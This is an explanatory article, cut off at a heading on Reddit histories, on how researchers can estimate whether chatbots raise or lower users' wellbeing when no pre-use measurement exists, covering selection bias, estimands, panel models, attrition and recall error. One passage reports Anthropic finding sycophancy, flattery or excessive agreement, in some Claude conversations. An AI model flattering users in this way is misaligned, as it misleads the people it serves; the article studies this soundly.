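# How to measure whether chatbots help or harm their users when nobody recorded how the users were before

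## What does it mean for a chatbot to change someone's wellbeing, and what is lost without a baseline?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best-known chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which learn to generate text by processing enormous amounts of it. People use them for help with spreadsheets, homework, recipes, symptoms and, less often, loneliness. Wellbeing is a less precise term, which *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) defines, drawing on established theories, as functioning well and judging one's own life and relationships favourably. Research on chatbots and wellbeing tries to establish whether using chatbots leaves people's wellbeing better or worse than it would have been without them.

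Research on how chatbots affect wellbeing began after people were already using them. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by early 2026 at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Hardly any of them had filled in a wellbeing questionnaire beforehand. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) points out that researchers also often began studying the effects of smartphones, video games and social media well after these had become part of everyday life. Anthropic hopes to be earlier this time, but the roughly 2,000 people in its study were already Claude users when they answered the first survey.

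Researchers would most like to have a pre-exposure baseline, a measurement of a person's wellbeing taken before they first used a chatbot, but this usually doesn't exist. They can work around the gap by comparing users with one another, finding older records, running experiments, or using a ban or product change as a natural experiment. But these methods estimate different things, and much of the disagreement about chatbots and wellbeing comes from treating their results as answers to the same question.

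### What the questionnaires measure

Most studies rely on short questionnaires that psychologists have tested on large populations. Five come up again and again.

| Measure | What it covers | Range | A higher score is |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO-5 Well-Being Index | Good spirits, calm, energy, rest and interest in life over the past two weeks | 0–100 | better |
| UCLA Loneliness Scale (version 3) | Twenty questions on how often a person feels alone, left out or close to others | 20–80 | worse |
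| PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) | Nine symptoms of depression over the past two weeks | 0–27 | worse |
| GAD-7 (Generalised Anxiety Disorder scale) | Seven symptoms of anxiety over the past two weeks | 0–21 | worse |
| Satisfaction With Life Scale | Five statements about one's life as a whole | 5–35 | better |

Several of these have shorter versions. Because the score ranges differ, researchers often express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much scores typically vary among people.

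The scales overlap, but they are not interchangeable. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) groups loneliness scales with measures of a person's social ties, symptom scales with tests of personality and general intelligence, and life satisfaction with measures of wellbeing itself. Within that last group, it separates pleasure and contentment from growth, meaning and purpose. One chatbot could move these measures in different directions. For example, a chatbot that answers a health worry at midnight may lower someone's anxiety but also remove their reason to ring their sister.

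A claim that chatbots "harm wellbeing" is incomplete unless it names the scale, because a study can find a change on one scale and little or none on another. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks. Loneliness fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation relative to people who gave them up for a single day, but emotional state and broader psychological wellbeing showed no significant change. If the team had measured only mood, it would have missed the effect. *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) reports that life satisfaction barely moved over six months, while people's sense of their own capability fell by 0.09 points on a five-point scale, and by 0.27 among 18- to 24-year-olds. Anthropic wrote its own questions, so these figures aren't comparable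 with those in the table above.

### Two outcomes, of which one happens

Take a nurse who began using ChatGPT last winter and scores 56 on the WHO-5 today. Had she never started, she would have some score today as well, perhaps 52, perhaps 64. Write Y(1) for her score with the chatbot and Y(0) for her score without it. The effect of the chatbot on her is

effect = Y(1) − Y(0)

with both scores belonging to the same woman on the same day. Statisticians call the two scores potential outcomes. The one that never came about is the counterfactual: what would have happened to the same person under a different exposure.

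The nurse scored 56 after using the chatbot, which is her Y(1), but nobody can observe her Y(0), the score she would have had without it. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and neither a better questionnaire nor a larger sample solves it. A pre-exposure baseline wouldn't supply the missing number either. If she scored 60 last autumn, her Y(0) now could still be different, because she may since have changed wards, slept badly or split up with someone, all of which would have happened without the chatbot too.

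Researchers instead find a stand-in. *Extending the sufficient component cause model*, a paper on epidemiological method, says this works if the stand-ins have the same potential outcomes as the people they replace. Finding such a match for a single nurse is hopeless, but it is only difficult for a group, because the stand-ins just have to match on average. Nearly every result in this field is therefore an average over many people. The average effect can be zero even when the chatbot helped some people a good deal and hurt others.

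Writing Y(1) and Y(0) as if only the nurse's own use mattered also assumes that one person's outcome doesn't depend on whether anyone else gets the treatment. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), a textbook, calls this assumption no interference, and chatbots may well violate it. If the nurse's friends have started taking their troubles to ChatGPT, her evenings may be quieter whether or not she uses it herself. Denton and colleagues describe this sort of spillover on a larger scale, where widespread use weakens norms of give and take across a community. Where such spillover occurs, chatbots affect non-users too, and comparing users with non-users will miss the part of the effect that both groups share.

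### A gap of −5 that contains a benefit

Suppose a survey finds that chatbot users average 55 on the WHO-5 and non-users average 60. Without a baseline, this gap doesn't show that chatbots lowered users' scores by five points.

Now suppose we could look into the other world and learn that these same users would have averaged 53 without the chatbot. Then the chatbot raised their score by two points, and the sum comes apart like this:

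- raw gap: 55 − 60 = −5
- effect on the users: 55 − 53 = +2
- selection difference: 53 − 60 = −7

and −5 = (+2) + (−7). The users were going to score seven points below the non-users anyway. The chatbot closed some of that distance, and the survey made it look like the cause.

The trick in the algebra is to subtract the users' average Y(0) and add it straight back. In general,

average Y(1) of users − average Y(0) of non-users = [average Y(1) of users − average Y(0) of users] + [average Y(0) of users − average Y(0) of non-users].

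We can compute the left side from a survey. Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls it the prima facie effect, meaning the effect at first glance. The first bracket on the right is the effect on the people who use the chatbot, and the second is selection bias. Both contain the users' average Y(0), which nobody knows. If it were 60 instead of 53, the whole gap would be harm. If it were 63, the harm would be eight points, larger than the gap. The survey alone shows only that the missing average lies between 0 and 100, so the effect could be anywhere from −45 to +55. Narrowing that range requires an assumption or a research design.

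Selection arises because people choose whether to use a chatbot. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* gives an example in which smoking marijuana has no effect on how long people live, yet smokers and non-smokers have different lifespans because whatever inclines people to smoke is also tied to their health. For chatbots, a confounder is something that affects both use and wellbeing and so makes them move together. Insomnia and unemployment would both qualify, since each lowers mood and leaves people with more time to use a chatbot.

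Confounders can also make chatbots look more beneficial than they are. Faisal reports that heavier users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had slightly higher life satisfaction. The tool may help, or people with interesting, well-paid programming jobs may use it more and have been content to begin with. Finding no difference between users and the general public is just as ambiguous. Just under 70 percent of Anthropic's respondents said life was going well or very well, close to the figure for the general public. That result is equally consistent with a chatbot that has no effect, a harmful one whose users started out better off than average, or a helpful one whose users started out worse off.

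The +2 in the example is the effect on users only. Non-users might respond differently. If the chatbot would lower their wellbeing from 60 to 59, the effect on them is −1, and the average effect in a population split evenly between the two groups is +0.5. All three numbers are correct, but each describes a different group. A regulator thinking about current users needs the +2, while a school deciding whether to give the program to everybody needs the +0.5.

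### Three different things that may be missing

"There is no baseline" can describe three separate gaps in the evidence, and a study may suffer from one of them without the others.

The user's own earlier score may be missing. With it, a researcher could check whether users were already worse off than non-users before they began, which is the most direct evidence available on the −7. But a simple before-and-after comparison can still mislead. If the users in the example had averaged 58 before they started, it would show a fall of three points, even though the chatbot had raised their scores by two. Their lives were getting harder, and without the chatbot their scores would have fallen by five points.

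A study may lack a comparison group of people who have never used a chatbot. Such people live through the same winters, elections and layoffs as users, so comparing the two groups helps separate the chatbot's effect from that of everything else that happened in the meantime. Zhao and colleagues remark that never-users are becoming scarce. Bengio and colleagues put use above half the population in some countries and probably below a tenth across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Plenty of never-users therefore remain, but many of them live in places that differ from the high-use countries in income, language, age and much else. In countries where most people have tried a chatbot, those who haven't are also an unusual group.

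The date when someone began using chatbots may be missing, a problem that gets too little attention. Suppose someone answered a health survey in June 2023. That answer is a pre-exposure baseline if they first used ChatGPT in September 2023, but not if they first used it in March. Companies know when an account was created, but not whether its owner had already used a chatbot through another account. Someone who signed up for Claude in 2026 may have spent two years using ChatGPT through a work login. Mitchell and colleagues also note that companies hold most records of real conversations, which outside researchers can't access.

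### Why the first survey in a study is usually too late

The baseline in published studies is nearly always a measurement taken when the study begins, and by then participants have typically been using chatbots for months or years. Zhao and colleagues required participants to have used ChatGPT for at least a month and for at least fifteen minutes a day. *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) used survey waves that began in June 2024, when ChatGPT had been public for a year and a half, and its participants reported at baseline how often they already used generative AI.

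Suppose the users who score 55, and would have scored 53 without the chatbot, gained those two points in their first three months, and a study enrols them after a year. They score 55 on both the first survey and the follow-up, so the study measures no change, and a hasty reader will conclude that chatbots have no effect on wellbeing. Statistical adjustment can make this worse. An analyst who compares users with non-users may hold the study baseline constant to remove earlier differences between the groups, but this also removes any effect the chatbot had before the study began.

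Studies that recruit current users also miss the people who quit. Suppose a hundred people start using a companion app. Eighty gain three points on a wellbeing scale, and twenty lose seven and delete the app within a month. The average effect of starting is (80 × 3 − 20 × 7) / 100, or +1. A study that recruits current users a year later would include only the eighty, for whom the effect was +3. A study could just as easily underestimate the effect, if people who feel better stop needing the app and leave while the unhappy stay on.

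A study baseline is still the right starting point for learning what happens to today's users from today onwards, but not for learning what chatbots have done to us so far, which is the question most people have in mind.

### Four effects that share a name

The tutorial *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* tells researchers to begin by stating a well-defined causal question and the population to whom the answer should apply. This gives them an estimand, which is the exact effect a study tries to estimate, for whom, compared with what, and over what period. Chatbot research uses at least four estimands, and the public tends to hear all four described as "the effect of AI on wellbeing".

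One can be positive while another is negative for the same people at the same moment. The users from before score 55 now, and the invented scores below show how they would be doing under four alternatives.

| Estimand | The alternative | Score under the alternative | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting against never starting | They never used a chatbot | 53 | +2 |
| Continuing against stopping | They gave it up two weeks ago | 56 | −1 |
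| One model version against another | They had the previous version | 54 | +1 |
| More use against less | They used it half as much | 57 | −2 |

A chatbot may have helped many of its users write job applications in their first year, and they still have the jobs. They would keep that benefit even if they stopped using the chatbot tomorrow. But their current use may take up evenings they used to spend with other people. In that case, starting was good for them, and stopping now would be good for them too. Four careful research teams could therefore publish four findings that seem to contradict each other but are compatible.

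When parents and legislators ask whether chatbots help or harm people, they usually mean to compare starting to use one with never starting. The lack of a pre-exposure baseline weakens this comparison the most. A researcher can still recruit people who have never used a chatbot and give one to some of them, but the result will describe late adopters, who may have little in common with people who signed up in 2022.

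Zhao and colleagues estimated the effect of continuing to use AI compared with stopping for two weeks. Stopping doesn't return people to how they were before they started. A person who quits has to rebuild routines, find other help with work, and perhaps reconnect with friends who drifted away, and two weeks may be too short for the full losses or gains to appear. The result applies only to established users who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week.

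A developer deciding which model to release will naturally compare versions. In a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 participants, which OpenAI described in 2025, a team from the MIT Media Lab tested how ChatGPT features such as the model's personality and the choice between text and voice affected users. Trials of this kind can rank the versions but can't show whether any of them is better than no chatbot. If one version raises people's scores by three points and another raises them by one, the second looks two points worse even though it helps. The same difference would appear if the first version lowered scores by one point and the second lowered them by three.

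The remaining comparison, between more use and less, is the easiest of the four to study because companies have usage logs and surveys can ask people how often they use chatbots. Perlis and colleagues counted several times a week as frequent use. Anthropic matched survey answers to activity on Claude.ai, and Faisal reports that minutes, days and numbers of conversations had almost no relation to any of its four wellbeing scores. Even if selection played no part in that result, it would be weak evidence about the effect of starting to use a chatbot. If the first ten minutes a day do all the good or all the damage, light and heavy users will have similar scores, but both groups' scores will differ from what they would have been if they had never started.

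## What can be learned by comparing people who use chatbots differently?

The easiest way to study chatbots and wellbeing is to survey existing users and compare those who use chatbots a lot, or for company, with those who don't. Such surveys can show that two things go together, for example that people who treat chatbots as companions tend to have lower wellbeing. It is much harder to learn why from a survey, because how people already feel can influence how much they use a chatbot, what they use it for, whether they keep using it, and whether they answer the researcher's emails.

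### What Anthropic found among Claude users

Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026, and 624 of them answered again in September. It matched their answers to 28 days of usage logs, according to *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

The questionnaire covered life satisfaction, capability (how able people feel), self-knowledge (how clearly they know what they think and why) and relationships. It also covered what Anthropic calls intentionality, meaning whether people use AI on purpose and feel in control of how much they use it. The figures below come from 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a long Chinese summary of Anthropic's report.

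| Measure | Positive answers in March | Correlation with intentionality | Change by September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 70% | 0.17 | not significant |
| Capability | 92% | 0.21 | fell from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5 |
| Self-knowledge | 85% | 0.36 | not significant |
| Relationships | 60% | 0.29 | not significant |

A correlation of 0 means that two measures have no linear relationship, and 1 means that they have a perfect positive one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation the two have in common, which is about 13 percent for intentionality and self-knowledge and about 3 percent for intentionality and life satisfaction. These links are modest but stronger than the near-zero ones with time spent on Claude.ai. The heaviest 5 percent and 1 percent of users didn't score significantly lower than the rest, though both groups were small.

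Noisy questions can't be hiding a strong link with time spent. Anthropic's scales had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.60 to 0.69, 凤凰网 reports. Alpha measures how well the questions in a scale agree with one another, with a maximum of 1, and these values are middling. Noise in a scale multiplies its correlations by roughly the square root of its reliability, so at a reliability of 0.65, a true correlation of 0.10 would show up as about 0.08. The logs are a bigger worry. They cover only four weeks, and they contain nothing about other chatbots, so someone who asks Claude about spreadsheets and talks to ChatGPT every evening would count as a light user.

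The links with intentionality have a different weakness, because the same people rated both their intentionality and their wellbeing on the same form. Some people tick high numbers whatever the question. When Anthropic allowed for this habit, intentionality still had a clear link with self-knowledge and relationships, but its links with capability and life satisfaction weakened. The surviving links may also exist because wellbeing affects how people use chatbots. According to 虎嗅网, Anthropic guesses that people who know what they want find it easier to decide when to use AI, and that people who feel cut off from others open a chatbot when they could have asked a friend.

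Anthropic also interviewed several hundred users about what AI had changed. Of the 578 who discussed their relationships, 48 percent said AI had changed nothing, and 7 percent said they now turned to AI instead of asking another person for help. Of the 535 who discussed their skills, 80 percent said they had improved a skill or gained a new one, and 15 percent said a skill had got worse. The people who reported a decline didn't rate their overall capability significantly lower than everyone else did. Anthropic suspects they count the AI's abilities as their own. If so, the capability scale could miss a real loss of skill, and Anthropic ran no objective tests to detect it.

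The six-month fall in capability is the only result that comes from following the same people over time, but Anthropic can't attribute it to Claude because the study had no comparison group of non-users. Many young people start a course or a job in September, so 18- to 24-year-olds, whose scores fell most, might have felt less able that month anyway. Surveying a few hundred non-users of the same age in the same two months would have helped to settle this. Faisal reports that Anthropic accepts the study can't show whether AI use affects wellbeing, wellbeing affects AI use, or something else affects both.

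### What people talk about on Character.AI

Most Claude users in that survey were not looking for company. Character.AI attracts different users, who chat with invented characters such as romantic partners, mentors and figures from fiction. Other users have built many of these characters. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used the platform. They measured wellbeing with six questions covering life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, support and belonging. Of the participants, 237 also donated their chat histories, containing 4,664 sessions and 464,687 messages.

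The share of people who appeared to use chatbots for companionship depended heavily on how use was measured. Only 11.8 percent of participants picked companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51 percent used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when they described the relationship in their own words. Among those who donated chats, 92.9 percent had at least one conversation that a language model classified as companionship. A survey that asked only for the main reason would have put many people who talk to a chatbot as a friend in the comparison group.

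People who named companionship as their main purpose scored 0.48 lower on wellbeing, in the study's standardised units (95 percent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.70 lower). The gap was wider among those who used the chatbots intensively or told them more about themselves. Yet across the whole sample, more intensive use went with higher wellbeing, so a study that asked only about the amount of use would have missed the lower wellbeing among people who mainly wanted companionship.

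### Were companionship users already lonely?

The obvious alternative explanation for the 0.48 gap is that unhappy people seek company. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence of this, since people with fewer close contacts were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. The difference was small, though. By a rough calculation from their published coefficient, companionship users' networks were about 0.3 SD smaller than other users'. If each SD of network size adds 0.3 SD of wellbeing, smaller networks would explain about 0.09 of the 0.48, even if the researchers had not adjusted for them.

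That leaves plenty of room for everything the survey didn't ask about. Network size, age, gender, relationship status and time on the platform together explained only about 3 percent of the variation in who named companionship as their main purpose. Suppose some recent blow, such as a bereavement or a spell of depression, lowers wellbeing by a full standard deviation. If 60 percent of companionship users had suffered one before they signed up, compared with 12 percent of other users, the expected gap would be

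(0.60 − 0.12) × 1 = 0.48

and the chatbot would have done nothing at all. If the figure were 70 percent, the expected gap would be 0.58, and an observed gap of 0.48 would mean that the chatbot had helped. These are large imbalances, but companionship users are a small group that went looking for company, so they aren't absurd ones.

Adjusting for measured differences can remove part of the problem. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic found clear sycophancy, meaning flattery or excessive agreement, in 8 percent of women's conversations with Claude and 2.6 percent of men's. Counted per user, the gap was 6.1 percentage points, and it shrank to 2.3 after Anthropic adjusted for the type of conversation. Most of the apparent difference therefore came from what women and men talked about. Anthropic could make this adjustment because it had the conversations, but it had no comparable record of how users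 felt in the month before they opened an account. Researchers can sometimes match people on earlier records from other sources.

### Heavy use as a result

People's wellbeing can affect how much they use chatbots, which researchers call reverse causation. If a man's partner leaves him on Monday, he might talk to a chatbot for four hours on Tuesday and fill in a wellbeing survey on Wednesday. He will appear in the data as a heavy user with a low score, and researchers can't use the survey to distinguish him from someone who is miserable because of the chatting.

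A chatbot's effects can also determine how much people use it. Suppose a hundred people who all score 53 on the WHO-5 start using the same app. It raises the scores of half of them by four points and does nothing for the rest. The people it helps settle into using it for an hour a day, and the others drop to ten minutes. A year later, a survey finds that heavy users score 57 and light users score 53. The app did help the heavy users, but the light users would gain nothing by increasing their use to an hour, so it would be wrong to infer from the survey that an extra fifty minutes a day raises scores by four points.

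This is a practical problem because people's habits on Character.AI change over time, so any single survey measures them partway through that change. Zhang and colleagues found that people who had been on the platform longer used it more intensively. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed users again after an average of twelve months. Of the 331 people who answered both surveys and were still using chatbots, 173 described their use in terms of companionship in the first survey and 217 did in the second.

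A randomized trial protects a comparison from prior differences between people only if the groups being compared were randomly assigned. In the four-week ChatGPT trial described in MIT Media Lab's *openai mit research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, heavier use was linked to worse outcomes, but participants chose how much to use ChatGPT.

### The users who had already left

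Leaving out people who have quit causes survivor bias, which 凤凰网 lists among the limitations that Anthropic acknowledges. This bias affects one of the more reassuring results, that wellbeing on Claude.ai had almost no relationship with how long someone had been a user. Suppose that each year of use lowered people's scores by one point, but the unhappiest users also left each year, which raised the average among those remaining by one point. New users and three-year users would then have the same average, just as they would if Claude had no effect.

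The Character.AI follow-up did better here because the researchers went back to everyone in the first survey, including people who had since stopped. Of the 439 who answered, 108, or about a quarter, had quit within a year. The odds of continuing almost doubled with each unit of intensity of use at the start, so a new survey of current users would overrepresent intensive users relative to the original group. Using chatbots for companionship didn't predict who stayed.

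Tracking down people who quit can show how they are doing, but not how the chatbot affected them. Someone may quit because the app made them feel worse, because they got a girlfriend, or because their subscription ran out. Their later wellbeing reflects their reason for quitting as well as the effect of quitting. The study also could not include anyone who quit before the first survey.

### Does use come before loneliness, or after it?

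Researchers who survey the same people more than once can look at which change comes first. Folk and Dunn followed people for twelve months in a 2026 *Psychological Science* study. Zhang and colleagues group it with studies that link AI companions to greater loneliness, problematic reliance or less social contact offline.

The standard tool for this sort of data is the cross-lagged panel model. In its simplest form it consists of two equations:

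later loneliness = c × earlier loneliness + d × earlier use + error

later use = a × earlier use + b × earlier loneliness + error

The researcher interprets d as the link from use to later loneliness and b as the link from loneliness to later use. Holding earlier loneliness constant is meant to account for people who were already lonely. If d is positive and b is zero, use seems to come first. If both are positive, researchers usually interpret this as use and loneliness increasing each other.

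The trouble is that stable differences between people can make both numbers positive when neither thing affects the other. Suppose everyone has a usual level of loneliness and a usual level of chatbot use, and that people with more of one tend to have more of the other, perhaps because both go with shyness. Each survey picks up the usual level plus whatever happened that week. Let a person's loneliness on one survey correlate 0.6 with their loneliness on the next, and let loneliness and use correlate 0.3, whether they come from the same survey or from different ones. The formula for a regression with two predictors gives

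d = (0.3 − 0.6 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.3²) = 0.12 / 0.91 ≈ 0.13

If use is as stable as loneliness, b is also 0.13. The estimates then suggest that loneliness and chatbot use increase each other, even though neither affects the other in this example. This happens because one survey only roughly measures how lonely someone usually is. The person's chatbot use carries some extra information about that, so it helps to predict their next loneliness score.

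The same objection applies to part of the Character.AI follow-up. Zhang and colleagues found that intensive use at the first survey predicted more companionship use at the second (coefficient 0.32), and that early companionship use predicted more intensive use later (0.40). They suggest that the two reinforce each other. That may be true, but both coefficients would also be positive if some people consistently liked talking to invented characters more than others did.

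Their results on wellbeing are weaker than the paper's subtitle, *Sustained AI Companionship Predicts Lower Well-Being Through Lower Human Interaction*, might suggest. Once the researchers accounted for earlier wellbeing and later use, earlier use had no significant direct link with later wellbeing (the coefficients were −0.03 or −0.04). They did find an indirect path, in which people who used chatbots intensively at first tended to keep doing so, and those who still did had lower wellbeing. The estimate for this path was −0.03 for intensity and −0.02 for both companionship and self-disclosure.

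A second path linked chatbot use to wellbeing through time spent with other people. Chatbot intensity one standard deviation (SD) higher at the follow-up was associated with 0.17 SD less time with others in person, and one SD more time in person was associated with about 0.14 SD higher wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives an indirect association of about 0.024 SD lower wellbeing for each SD of chatbot intensity.

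Even that small figure doesn't show which change came first, because the later chatbot use, the time spent with others and the later wellbeing were all measured in the second survey. The model would fit someone who became depressed in month ten, stopped seeing friends and began spending evenings on Character.AI just as well as someone who spent evenings on Character.AI instead of with friends and became depressed as a result.

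With three or more surveys, a researcher can estimate each person's usual chatbot use and loneliness, then test whether people are lonelier than usual after a period in which they used chatbots more than usual. This removes the influence of differences between people that stay fixed throughout the study, such as a shy temperament. Changes in people's lives can still distort the result. For example, losing a job between the first and second surveys could increase someone's chatbot use immediately and their loneliness a few months later. Surveys six months apart will also miss short-lived effects, such as a low mood that lasts three days after a bad evening with a chatbot.

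### The people who didn't answer the second survey

Anthropic's study lost 72 percent of its participants between March and September, and the Character.AI study lost 63 percent over about a year. Losing people makes estimates less precise, but the greater danger is that those who return may differ from those who don't. Capability fell by an average of 0.09 points among the 624 Claude users who came back. If it rose by an average of 0.04 points among the 1,568 who didn't, the average for the original group did not fall.

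One remedy is the Heckman correction. The researcher first estimates how likely each participant was to return, given their answers to the first survey. The second step allows for unmeasured factors that may affect both returning and the outcome, and estimates how strongly they link the two. The strength of this link is called the selection correlation. Zhang and colleagues report selection correlations of 0.29 to 0.37 in their models of later chatbot engagement. Participants who were more likely to return than expected from their first answers also tended to be more engaged with chatbots than expected.

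The correction is larger for people who were less likely to return. If the selection correlation is 0.3, returners who had a 60 percent chance of coming back would be about 0.19 standard deviations more engaged than otherwise predicted, measured on the part of engagement that the first survey can't predict. For returners who had only a 20 percent chance, the figure is about 0.42, because the few who came back were more unusual. The model subtracts these amounts to estimate what the results would have been if everyone had answered.

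The correction assumes, first, that the unmeasured influences on returning and on the outcome follow a joint bell curve. This is hard to check because the outcomes of people who didn't return are unknown. It could also plausibly be false. Some users may ignore the second survey because life is going well and they are busy, and others because they feel too overwhelmed to answer email, and a single correlation can't describe both groups.

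The correction also works much better if something affects whether people return but is unrelated to the outcome. A researcher could arrange this by randomly offering participants either $10 or $30. If the $30 group answers more often and has lower average wellbeing, the people brought back by the extra money must have been doing worse, which is a clue about the people no payment would have reached. Otherwise, the correction depends almost entirely on the assumed bell curve, and small departures from it can change the result a good deal.

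A selection correlation is also specific to one outcome. People who like chatbots may be keener to answer surveys about them, which would explain the positive correlations for engagement. But we would still know little about whether the people who dropped out were happier or sadder than the rest.

### Finding people at risk

A predictor can be useful even if it isn't a cause. If people who turn to chatbots for company are more likely to be struggling, a developer has a reason to look after that group, whether the struggles or the chatbot use came first. The developer might show them where to find human help, or test new models on similar conversations before release. But it can't conclude that discouraging companionship would make them feel better.

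Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, looked for such warning signs by following up 114 adults from a five-week experiment in 2024. They asked about problematic use, meaning use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with the rest of life. Of the personal characteristics they examined, only age reliably predicted it, while gender, education, loneliness, impulsivity and mental health status did not. People's motives for using AI a year earlier predicted it better. Those with stronger motives of any kind, from escaping stress to getting things done, had higher scores later. Using AI to manage feelings accounted for more of this link than how often people used it.

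The study measured problematic use only at the end, so some participants may already have had the problem when they described their motives. The team also based its measure on a questionnaire that counts turning to the chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety as a sign of problematic use. People who use AI to manage their feelings will score higher on such a question almost by definition. With 114 participants, the result justifies a larger study that measures problematic use at the start and the end.

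The Claude survey, the first Character.AI survey and the follow-up by Suh and colleagues all support the hypothesis that what people use chatbots for matters more than how long they spend on them. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because in all three studies unhappy people may have chosen different uses from happy people, and that alone could produce the pattern. A trial could test the hypothesis by keeping the time the same and randomly assigning people to a chatbot that acts as a friend or one that doesn't. This would be more informative than randomly assigning people to ten minutes or an hour a day, since time seems to matter less.

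## Can the missing baseline be rebuilt from other records?

Someone who began using ChatGPT in 2023 may remember how they were in 2022, or may have left other evidence of it, such as answers to a national survey, a prescription record or years of forum posts. Any of these can stand in for the missing pre-exposure baseline. Memory is the easiest to collect but the least reliable.

### Asking people how they used to feel

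The simplest approach is a transition question, which asks whether something has changed since an earlier date. *Measuring Outcomes in Evaluations of Interventions to Prevent Youth Crime and Violence* describes such questions as an option for youth programmes that have no baseline measurement. Participants answer "more", "about the same" or "less", then say by how much. A chatbot company could ask all its users now whether they are more satisfied with life than before they signed up.

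Prati and Senik (2020), in *Feeling Good or Feeling Better?*, tested how well people recall changes in their life satisfaction. They used the British Household Panel Survey, which asked the same people every year to rate their life satisfaction from 1 to 7 and to say whether they were more or less satisfied than a year earlier. Across nearly 112,000 answers, the recalled change matched the change in scores a little less than half the time. People recalled an improvement that wasn't in their scores in about 17 percent of answers, and a decline that wasn't in their scores in about 8 percent. Of the people who said they had become more satisfied, only about a third had raised their score.

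Some of these mismatches come from rounding. A person whose satisfaction rises from 5.1 to 5.4 will tick 5 both times and then truthfully report an improvement. But rounding should hide small rises and falls about equally often, and here unrecorded improvements outnumbered unrecorded declines two to one.

The errors also depended on how people felt when they answered. Among those who currently scored 6, 23 percent reported an improvement and 3 percent a decline that the records did not show. Unhappy people tended to exaggerate how much worse things had become. Prati and Senik found the same asymmetry in *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better*, among more than 60,000 adults in the United States, France, Britain and Germany.

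This is worse for chatbot research than an error that affects everyone equally. Suppose companionship users have always averaged 50 for wellbeing and other users have always averaged 60. If the first group remembers having been at 51 and the second at 58, companionship users seem to have lost a point and the others seem to have gained two. A researcher would report that companionship use caused a three-point harm, although neither group changed. The British respondents also had to look back only one year, while someone who started using ChatGPT in early 2023 has to look back nearly four.

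### When people change their standards

Even perfect records of old answers can mislead if people now mean something different by the same answers. A man might rate his friendships 8 out of 10, then 6 after six months with a chatbot that always replies and never interrupts. He may be seeing his friends less, or the same friends may seem less attentive compared with the chatbot. Quality-of-life researchers call the second possibility response shift, a change in a person's internal standards, values or idea of what the question is about.

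The usual remedy is a retrospective pretest, or then-test. Participants complete the follow-up questionnaire and then answer the same questions again about how they were at the start. As *Increased Effect Sizes in a Mindfulness- and Yoga-Based Intervention* explains, both sets of answers should then rest on the standards people hold today. If the man now gives his earlier friendships a 5, the arithmetic is

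- ordinary change: 6 − 8 = −2
- change by today's standards: 6 − 5 = +1
- response shift: 8 − 5 = 3

so a loss turns into a gain. In the mindfulness study, the estimated benefits of the course grew after this adjustment. They would also have grown if people who had just finished a course simply assumed that they must have been worse off before it.

Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, asked 24 cancer patients to think aloud while answering seven questions before radiotherapy, after it, and then once more about the earlier period. If the retrospective pretest worked as intended, patients would reason in the same way in the last two rounds, which took place on the same day. But the standards they judged themselves by differed in 83 cases between those two rounds, compared with 70 between the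 first and second. Patients thought back to the right period and described it as they had at the time in only 60 of 162 answers, although the median gap between interviews was 46 days. One man, asked about the week before his first interview, described his social life before his cancer diagnosis, even though an interviewer had just reminded him of the date.

The resulting error can be small. *Assessment of two different types of bias* found that medical students rated their earlier performance lower in hindsight than they had at the time, by less than 0.2 on a standardised scale. An error of that size hardly matters for a course in which students learn a great deal, but it matters more when measuring the effects of chatbots, because Zhao and colleagues' two-week break from AI lowered loneliness by only about 0.1 SD.

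Researchers could try to correct errors in recall. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* adjusted older hospital patients' then-test answers for recall bias. A chatbot study could find people whose answers from before 2022 survive, ask them to recall how they were then, and use their typical error to correct everyone else's recollections. This would work only if some old records exist and both groups misremember in the same way.

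### Surveys and health registers that predate chatbots

Household panels have such records. Understanding Society, the successor to the British Household Panel Survey, still follows many of the same people, so researchers can look up how satisfied they said they were before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They can also see whether someone's scores were already falling. Panels also include people who never took up chatbots.

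In Prati and Senik's data, 54 percent of answers differed from the previous year's by at least a point, so averaging several years is better than relying on one old score. Annual interviews can also miss whatever led someone to a chatbot. For example, if a woman answers in March, separates from her husband in September and starts using a companion app in October, her baseline predates the separation.

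Interviewers would also have to ask panel members when they first used a chatbot. People forget dates as well as feelings, but they can often check a date, and the welcome email may still be in their inbox. Mitchell and colleagues call for datasets that pair conversations with measures of how people are doing. Panel members who agreed to link their chat accounts to their survey histories would supply both, along with a real baseline.

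National health registers, such as those in the Nordic countries, date prescriptions and diagnoses precisely and lose track of very few people. They don't record loneliness, and they are safer as baselines than as outcomes because a chatbot can change who sees a doctor. A user with panic attacks will look healthier in the register if she asks ChatGPT about them and never makes an appointment, and sicker if the chatbot persuades her to make one.

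### Reddit histories as a baseline

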